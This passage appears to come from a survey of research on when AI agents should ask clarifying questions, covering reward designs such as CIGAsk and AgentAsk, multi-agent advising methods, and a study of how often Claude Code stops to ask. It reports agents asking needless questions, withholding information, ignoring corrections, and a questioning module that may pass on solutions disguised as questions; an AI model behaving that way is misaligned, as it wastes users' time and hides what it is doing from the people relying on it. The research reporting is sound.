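| Always answer at once | 14.3 | 1.3 | 0% | 52.3 | 42.4 | 0% |
| Always ask, then answer | 16.3 | −9.6 | 100% | 62.7 | 45.5 | 100% |
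| Untrained model told to reason about the costs | 16.4 | −20.1 | 54% | 50.0 | 33.0 | 16% |
| Trained model | 19.9 | 6.6 | 40% | 65.7 | 54.3 | 43% |
| Best sequence in hindsight | 23.1 | 15.8 | 36% | 73.9 | 65.2 | 43% |

On PACIFIC, the trained model was more accurate than one that always asked, though it asked less than half as often. Training also taught it to write better questions and answers, so good timing accounts for only part of the gain. The rewards depend heavily on the highest penalty per word. When β is 5, a ten-word answer loses 50 points, which helps explain the negative scores.

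The trained model asked less often when questions carried a penalty. On AmbigQA, its share of conversations with a question fell from 55 per cent with no penalty to 18 per cent with a penalty of 20 points per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the penalties only in its prompt, asked more often instead, and its share rose from 24 to 50 per cent. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, with its share falling from 34 to 22 per cent.

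Getting the average right is easier than getting each decision right. When a rise from 0 to 20 points changed the best action for a query, the trained model made the correct change in 45 per cent of cases on AmbigQA and 62 per cent on PACIFIC.

### Rewarding a question for what its answer reveals

Berant and colleagues' method gives a reward only at the end of the conversation, so a good question can go unrewarded if the answer is wrong. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards each question separately. Its method, CIGAsk, is named after "counterfactual information gain".

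The method compares the conversation with an otherwise identical one that lacks the user's reply:

gain = log *P*(correct answer | with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model supplies both probabilities, so the measure stays the same while the assistant learns. Suppose a user asks about an operating loss in a table that covers 2018 and 2019, and the assistant asks which year. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 40 per cent (invented figures), the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this gain by 0.3 and adds it to the other rewards, the largest of which is accuracy, scored from 0 to 1.

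Despite its name, this is closer to the value of information than to information gain as defined earlier, because it counts only what the reply reveals about the correct answer. A reply about the pan would score zero, since it wouldn't make the right dinner any more likely.

This reward distinguishes useful questions from less useful ones, but it doesn't penalize the assistant for failing to ask when it should have. Li and colleagues therefore add 0.3 if the assistant asks about an ambiguous query and subtract 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly has no effect on this part of the reward. There is also no penalty for each additional question.

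They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, and GPT-4o played a user who knew the intended meaning. The table shows results on PACIFIC. The first four methods used the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
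| ReAct | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, 3 billion parameters | 0.673 | 54% | 18% |
| CIGAsk, 7 billion parameters | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

ReAct asked clarifying questions more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved the answers, but the resulting model never asked for clarification. Each part of the reward had its intended effect: removing the gain made the model's answers less accurate after it asked a question, and removing the bonus made it miss many more ambiguous queries.

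The 26 per cent in the last row is more serious than it looks, because only about 16 per cent of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 220 of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than Berant and colleagues on the same collection, but the results aren't comparable. The models and the mixture of queries differ, and Berant and colleagues' average includes conversations in which their model was told that questions were expensive.

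*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) completely separates the decision to ask from the choice of question. Its assistant answers questions about images. In one example, it has to say whether a photograph dates from the first or second half of the year, which depends on where the photographer was. One module decides whether any information is missing, another writes the question, and a third gives the answer. The question-writing module earns a reward if the user's reply changes the final answer, and further credit if its question resembles one written or approved by a person. The first reward reflects the idea that a useful reply has to affect what the assistant does, but it doesn't depend on whether the new answer is better. One round of clarification improved accuracy substantially, and further rounds added little.

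### Simulated users and assumed costs

All these methods use language models to play the user, and these simulated users tend to be unusually cooperative. They usually know exactly what they want and reply to every question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a less attentive user, who answered one question in five with something like "just go with your best guess". REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its attempt was final.

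They then checked the simulated user against people. Annotators read finished conversations, judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them, and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They disagreed most when the simulated user had rejected an answer, agreeing with the rejection in only 8 of 18 cases. This was partly because they overlooked conflicts with what the user had supposedly meant. But if real users are more lenient than the simulated one, an assistant that acts first will receive fewer corrections than in the simulation and will miss some that it needs.

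The costs are even further from human experience, because the researchers set them by hand. In the CondAmbigQA experiment, a message had no cost up to 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and its cost rose beyond that, so the assistant could ask any number of short questions at no cost. Berant and colleagues suggest that an assistant could infer the costs from a user's preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work. These methods can therefore show that an assistant responds sensibly to a given cost, but the right cost for interrupting someone remains unknown.

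### Do these methods choose the level of a question?

These methods decide whether to ask and what to ask about, but none explicitly chooses a level of abstraction. Most of the experiments involve answering a single query, so there is no hierarchy of actions to move through. REVOIR comes closest because it can compare any questions the model generates, broad or narrow. But it doesn't measure how much behaviour a question covers, and in ADAPT it can't stop halfway through cooking to check a step.

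The question with the highest value of information can be at either end of the hierarchy. In the dinner example, the better question was about the whole meal. Suppose, however, that the wrong pan would ruin either dish. Cooking pork in a random pan without asking anything would then be worth 3 points. Asking about the meal first would be worth 4, and asking about the pan first would be worth 5, although that question concerns only one small step.

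Looking one question ahead can favour broader questions for a different reason. Now suppose that pork and beef are equally likely, the wrong pan still ruins the dish, and the robot can order a takeaway worth 5 points. Knowing only the meal or only the pan would raise its chance of cooking successfully to 50 per cent, which is no better than the takeaway. A robot that looks one question ahead therefore orders the takeaway, even though asking both questions would be worth 8 points after costs. It would, however, ask a single confirmation question that covers both choices, such as "Pork in the iron pan?". A "yes" leads to a dinner worth 10 points and a "no" to the takeaway, for an average of 5.25 after the cost of asking.

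To apply this reasoning to the Minecraft-like task, a learner would need to estimate how well it can carry out each intention, as well as guess what its partner wants, because a "yes" to "Do I get coal first?" helps only if the learner can get coal. CEIL's learner acquires something like this skill estimate through practice, but REVOIR keeps no record of which tasks its assistant can carry out.

### How often do deployed agents stop to ask?

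Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 real-world sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports in a blog post about the study that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

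The study also lists the most common reasons why the agent stopped:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---:|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Vague requests, the main subject of the experiments above, account for only about one in eight of Claude's stops. Claude stops most often over how to do the work. The categories don't show how much behaviour each question covered, which could range from a single command for an approval to hours of programming for a choice between approaches. Claude sorted the conversations into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

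Users' own habits changed more clearly. By default, Claude Code requires approval for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5 per cent among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Experienced users thus rely less on approving each action and more on correcting the agent when something goes wrong. Some of this change may reflect who keeps using the product, and some users may just be changing a default they never liked.

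## How do agents learn to question one another?

The assistants in the last section could ask questions because their designers had given them a language or an explicit option to request information. Other researchers have removed that option to see whether agents learn to ask questions anyway, or have let agents advise one another while all of them are still learning. Teams of language models already have the language they need, but often don't use it to ask questions.

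### Asking without a language

Woodward and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small grids containing two kinds of object. In each task, picking up an object of one kind earned the pair 1 point, and picking up one of the other kind lost them 1 point. The teacher (the paper's "principal") always knew which kind earned points, but the learner (the "assistant") usually did not.

The agents could not send messages. Each could step in one of four directions or stand still, and could see the other agent only within a limited field of view. A task lasted ten time steps, and the agents updated their policies only after it ended. The learner therefore had to work out the target during the task by watching the teacher, which required memory. When the researchers replaced its network with one that had no memory, the learner never collected an object in the first experiment.

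Different conditions led to different behaviour:

| Experiment | What each agent sees | Cost of a teacher's step | What the learner came to do |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1A | The whole grid | 0 | Watch the teacher, then help |
| 1B | The whole grid | 0.4 | Watch one step or pause, then do most of the collecting |
| 2 | Adjacent cells | 0 | Follow the teacher until a step gives the target away |
| 3 | Adjacent cells | 0.1 | Approach the teacher and wait for an answer |

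In experiment 1B, the pair averaged 3.6 points per task, of which the learner collected 3.2. A teacher working alone scored only 1.2. Even a teacher that stood still gave the learner information, because it would have moved if the nearest objects had been the right kind.

In the first two experiments, the learner gets its information by watching. The third gives it a reason to ask.

### Why a question pays

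Experiment 3 takes place on a tiny L-shaped grid with one object. In half the tasks, the learner can see which kind of object is worth collecting, so the teacher doesn't know whether the learner needs help. The pair loses points for the teacher's steps but not for the learner's.

After training, a learner that did not know the target moved into the teacher's view. The teacher then moved until it could see the object. If the object was the right kind, the teacher took one more step towards it. Otherwise, the teacher stayed where it was. The learner collected the object if the teacher took the extra step and left it alone if not.

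A rough calculation shows why this arrangement is better than the alternatives. Suppose the object is worth collecting in half of the tasks and an answer takes the teacher two steps on average, though the paper gives neither figure. A learner that always knows the target earns an average of 0.5 points per task. One that knows it only half the time earns 0.25, because guessing in the other tasks gains nothing on average.

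| Teacher's strategy | Points from the object | Cost of the teacher's steps | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never tell | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always tell | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Tell only when asked | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The trained pairs averaged 0.5 points from the learner and −0.1 from the teacher, for a total of 0.4. This matches the last row, although the reported figures are rounded and vary by about 0.1 between pairs.

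### Are these moves really questions?

Woodward and colleagues support their claim with the scores and step-by-step traces of several tasks. The learner's 0.5 points are hard to explain unless it got information from the teacher. But it could also get information by going to look, as it did in experiment 2. Its approach counts as a question only if it causes the teacher to answer.

The scores don't show whether the learner is asking the teacher for the answer, because a teacher that always volunteered it would do only slightly worse. The printed traces don't show this either, since they cover only tasks in which the learner lacks the answer. One test would be to give the learner the target and see whether it stops approaching the teacher. Another would be to hide the learner from the teacher and see whether the teacher still makes the same moves. The paper reports neither test. The pairs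 were also trained and tested on the same eight tasks, which were all that the small grid allowed, so they may have learned a routine for each one.

In a fourth experiment, ten people played the teacher in a larger game, in which the agents saw images of fruit. People scored 3.8 on their own and 4.2 with a trained learner, compared with 4.6 for two trained agents. In 12 per cent of games, the learner misunderstood the person and collected only the wrong fruit. In this game, the teacher's steps carried no penalty and the learner never saw the target, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would recognise the silent approach as a question.

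Pairs of agents developed private habits. In experiment 2, for example, both agents tended to take their first step in a particular direction, but the direction differed from pair to pair. A new partner may not understand a way of asking that another pair invented, just as a newcomer may not understand the human architects' shorthand. The researchers suggest training each learner with many partners to prevent this.

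### Advice between beginners

In the work described so far, one agent has always known the answer. When a team learns a new task together, each agent may know only part of the task. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) had pairs of beginners advise each other. Their method, LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), uses action advising, in which one agent suggests a single primitive action to another.

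Each agent learns three policies. One carries out the task, one decides when to ask for advice, and one decides how to respond to a partner's request. An exchange goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses an action. It then looks at its situation and at the values it has estimated for its possible actions, and decides whether to ask.
2. If it asks, the partner compares the learner's values with its own estimates for the same situation. It suggests an action or declines.
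3. The learner carries out the suggested action in place of its own and learns from the result.

Either agent can take either role, and both can do so at once. Unlike the learner on the L-shaped grid, these agents have an "ask" option from the start and only have to learn when to use it.

It is hard to decide what to reward. If the partner earned the same reward as the learner does in the task, it would do best by dictating good moves. When Omidshafiei and colleagues tried this in a simple game, the pair scored well while the advice continued. But the agents performed poorly on their own afterwards, because the advice never included the exploratory moves they needed to learn from.

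They therefore reward advice for its effect on the learner. In the version that worked best, the request and the response each earn 1 point if the learner's own estimate of its future reward is above a set threshold after it has learned from the advice, and nothing otherwise. Training alternates between having the agents learn the task from scratch with their current advising policies and improving those policies with this reward.

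The researchers tested LeCTR in three small games. In the first, two agents choose between two actions five times, and their joint choices determine the payoff. In the second, they have to reach opposite goals in a corridor of 17 cells. The third is the same task in a room of 17 by 5 cells. The table shows average final scores.

| Method | Repeated choice | Corridor | Room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
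| Ask when uncertain | 1.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask when the choice matters | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| LeCTR | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The two rules in the middle come from earlier work. Under the second, the learner asks when its estimated values for good and bad actions are far apart, which is a crude version of the value of information. Both rules did worse than no advice at all. Poor answers may explain this, because the partner in those methods always suggested the action it would take itself, which can send the learner the wrong way in a game where the two have opposite goals. The comparison therefore shows that the whole LeCTR system works better, but not how much of the improvement comes from better-timed questions and how much from better answers.

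LeCTR's two agents in the corridor advised each other when advice carried no penalty. When each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.5 points, one agent became the main adviser and the other tended not to advise. In CEIL, a penalty for communication instead led the learner towards larger intentions. LeCTR's agents couldn't have done the same, since their advice never covered more than one action.

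### Advice about where to go

Many of the same researchers soon removed this limit in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced hierarchical multiagent teaching (HMAT). In HMAT, agents advise each other about subgoals. Each agent has a manager, which picks a destination every five time steps, and a worker, which chooses the movements to get there. The partner sees the destination the learner's manager has picked and may replace it with another, which the worker then heads for.

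In HMAT, the learner's partner automatically reviews every subgoal, much as CEIL's teacher confirms or corrects a proposed intention. The learner never asks questions and has no say in when the reviews happen.

The tasks require two agents to push a round box to a target. The box moves only when both push it together, so the reward doesn't change until they learn to cooperate. The one-box task pairs an agent that knows how to push the box to the target with a beginner. In the two-box task, one agent knows how to push a light box to the left and the other knows how to push a heavy box to the right, so each can teach the other.

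Subgoals should make advice more useful in such tasks. An attempt with two boxes lasts 100 time steps, so a partner that advises on every action makes 100 decisions, compared with 20 if it advises on subgoals. A single suggested step towards the box is also unlikely to change the reward, so it is hard to tell whether the suggestion was good. Five steps in the right direction are more likely to noticeably change it.

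A partner that gives advice needs to know which advice helped. The agents learn from random samples of past experience, so an improvement today may come from advice given many attempts ago. Kim and colleagues solve this with temporary copies of the agents. After an attempt with advice, the copies learn from that attempt alone and then practise without help. Their total reward during this practice becomes the reward for the advice. In a check against fully trained agents, this measure had a correlation of 0.946 with actual learning progress.

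The table shows the area under each method's learning curve, which is larger when agents learn faster or reach a higher level.

| Method | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---:|---:|
| No subgoals, no advice | 148 | 1,833 |
| Advice about actions | 274 | 2,608 |
| Subgoals, no advice | 427 | 4,288 |
| Subgoals, learner asks when the choice matters | 427 | 4,400 |
| The same, but the partner may decline | 433 | 4,691 |
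| HMAT | 458 | 5,032 |

HMAT performed best in both tasks, but most of its lead over the simplest method comes from having subgoals. In the two-box task, subgoals without advice raised the area by 2,455. Advice about subgoals then added 744, about the same as the 775 that advice about single actions added for agents without subgoals. The experiment therefore shows that agents with subgoals learn faster and that advice helps them further, but not that advice about a subgoal helps more than advice about an action.

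The agents with subgoals also had a head start, because Kim and colleagues had already trained their workers to reach random places. The agents without subgoals had no equivalent practice. CEIL's learner, by contrast, had to learn to reach places during its lessons.

The experiment comes closest to clarification questions about subgoals in the two methods where the learner asks. The learner follows a fixed rule for when to ask. Its requests helped little when the partner had to answer every one. Results were better when the partner could decline, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

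### Language models that carry on without asking

Agents built on language models can ask each other anything in plain words. Developers often give each agent a role, such as planner, programmer or tester, and have them pass messages until one produces the final answer. If a message is ambiguous, the receiving agent could ask the sender to clarify.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, examines how teams of LLM agents go wrong. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers annotated more than 1,600 records of teams working in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. They concluded that better models alone would not prevent them all, because even capable agents can fail in a badly organised team.

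One of the 14 failure types is failing to ask for clarification, when an agent proceeds despite an ambiguity. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same scheme to its own agents and puts this failure at 6.8 per cent, which is about a fifth of the failures it classifies as misalignment between agents. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9 per cent, and withholding information for 0.8 per cent.

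These figures may understate how often a question would have helped. An annotator has to choose a label for each failure, and an agent may repeat a step or drift from its task because it misunderstood an earlier message.

An answer helps only if the team uses it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates, in which agents saw one another's answers and could revise their own, with 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 per cent. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71 per cent of the failed debates and 20 per cent of the successful ones. They kept to a wrong view of the problem in 60 per cent of the failed debates and 8 per cent of the successful ones.

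Pitre and colleagues found that agents in failed debates had often received a correction or a better answer but did not act on it. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made the group more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts. These results suggest that agents that learned to ask questions would also have to learn to change their answers, although the study did not examine clarification questions as such.

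### A module that asks on the team's behalf

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing questions without changing the agents. First, they had several annotators examine every message between agents in 824 records of language-model teams. The annotators agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) and sorted the errors into four types. The examples come from the paper, with the questions shortened.

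| Type of error | Share | Example | Clarifying question |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong result passes down the chain | 36.8% | An agent takes a quarter of a whole book when the problem means a quarter of the unread pages | Does "one quarter" refer to what was left after Monday? |
| Data gap: a needed detail is missing | 29.1% | A plan for a program ignores empty input | Should the function handle an empty string? |
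| Referential drift: agents use a word or symbol differently | 27.3% | An agent attaches "20 less" to the wrong person's eggs | Does "20 less" compare Tank's own two rounds? |
| Capability gap: the agent lacks the right skill | 6.8% | An "economist" answers "2 years" when the problem is about a tree's growth in height | Can an engineer calculate the growth? |

The researchers then built AgentAsk, a separate module that reads each message before the next agent acts on it. Its input is the original request, the sender, the receiver, the message and some recent context. It decides whether to ask a question and, if so, chooses which agent to ask and writes the question. The reply corrects or completes the message, and the team continues its work.

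AgentAsk uses Qwen-3-4B, a small language model, and learns in two stages. A stronger model first labels messages from past runs with the type of error, the agent to ask and a suitable question, and AgentAsk learns to imitate these labels. Imitation can't teach it which questions are worth the delay, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning. Ignoring some weights, the reward at each message is

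*r* = *e* − λ × max(*c* − 1, 0) + *f*

Here *e* is 1 if the module asks and needs no further question about that message, −1 if it asks and then needs another, and 0 if it doesn't ask. *c* is the number of recent questions. The first carries no penalty, and each additional one increases the penalty by λ. The last term, *f*, is a bonus for using the right format. The module also gets a reward if the team's final answer is correct, and the weight of this reward increases during training.

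The first term rewards a pointless question about a perfectly clear message as much as a useful one, provided that it needs no follow-up. Only the reward for the final answer distinguishes between them. Both parts seem to be necessary. A team with the full reward solved 83.6 per cent of a set of programming problems. It solved 80.1 per cent without the first term and 79.7 per cent with only the reward for the final answer, barely better than the 79.0 per cent it solved without AgentAsk.

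### How much did the questions help?

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing frameworks and tested them on five collections of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The frameworks' agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Average accuracy rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points, depending on the framework. The paper's headline figure of "up to 4.69%" comes from a test that replaced AgentAsk with GPT-5 to estimate how much a much stronger questioner could achieve.

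The paper also says that AgentAsk adds less than 10 per cent to the running time and cost. The added cost stayed below that limit in all the detailed results, but AgentAsk added more than 10 per cent to the running time, and up to 19 per cent, in five of the 15 combinations of framework and test for which the paper gives times. GPT-5 added much more to the cost, between 18 and 44 per cent.

In the detailed results for one framework, MasRouter, the gains depend heavily on which model asks the questions. The gains below are averages over the five collections.

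| Model that asks | Training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Imitation only | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | None | 4.4 |

A second look by the same model that ran the agents helped only a little, so something else must explain the larger gains. Reinforcement learning improved results a lot with Qwen but only a little with Llama. Qwen may have learned to ask better questions, or it may be solving some of the problems itself and using its questions to pass on the solution.

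The examples make the second explanation plausible. In the first row of the table of errors, a reader finishes a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. The agent subtracts 40 pages and then 30, which leaves 50. AgentAsk asks whether the quarter refers to the remainder, and the agent changes its answer to 60. AgentAsk has read the problem, which already says "of the remainder", so it needs no information from another agent. Its question is a correction phrased as a request for confirmation. Comparing AgentAsk with a version that tells the agent about the mistake could show whether asking matters.

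The paper's measure of successful questions doesn't settle this. It counts a question as successful if AgentAsk asks no further question about the same message, so a mistake that AgentAsk fails to notice the second time would presumably also count as resolved. By this measure, one question was enough for 82.5 per cent of data gaps and 75.4 per cent of corrupted results, but only 58.3 per cent of drifting references and 49.5 per cent of capability gaps.

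AgentAsk also doesn't change the agents themselves. They answer its questions but never learn to ask their own, so without the module they will probably make the same mistakes again. In LeCTR, by contrast, each agent learns when to ask for advice, and the reward for giving advice depends on how much the advice improves the recipient's own policy.

The four types of error don't correspond to levels of abstraction either. A data gap can be one missing check for empty input or a missing requirement that affects the whole program. A capability gap usually concerns an entire subtask, because the module asks for a different agent to take it over, while a drifting symbol may affect one line of algebra. Lin and colleagues did not measure how much work each question covered, so we can't tell from their results whether AgentAsk's questions became broader as it learned.
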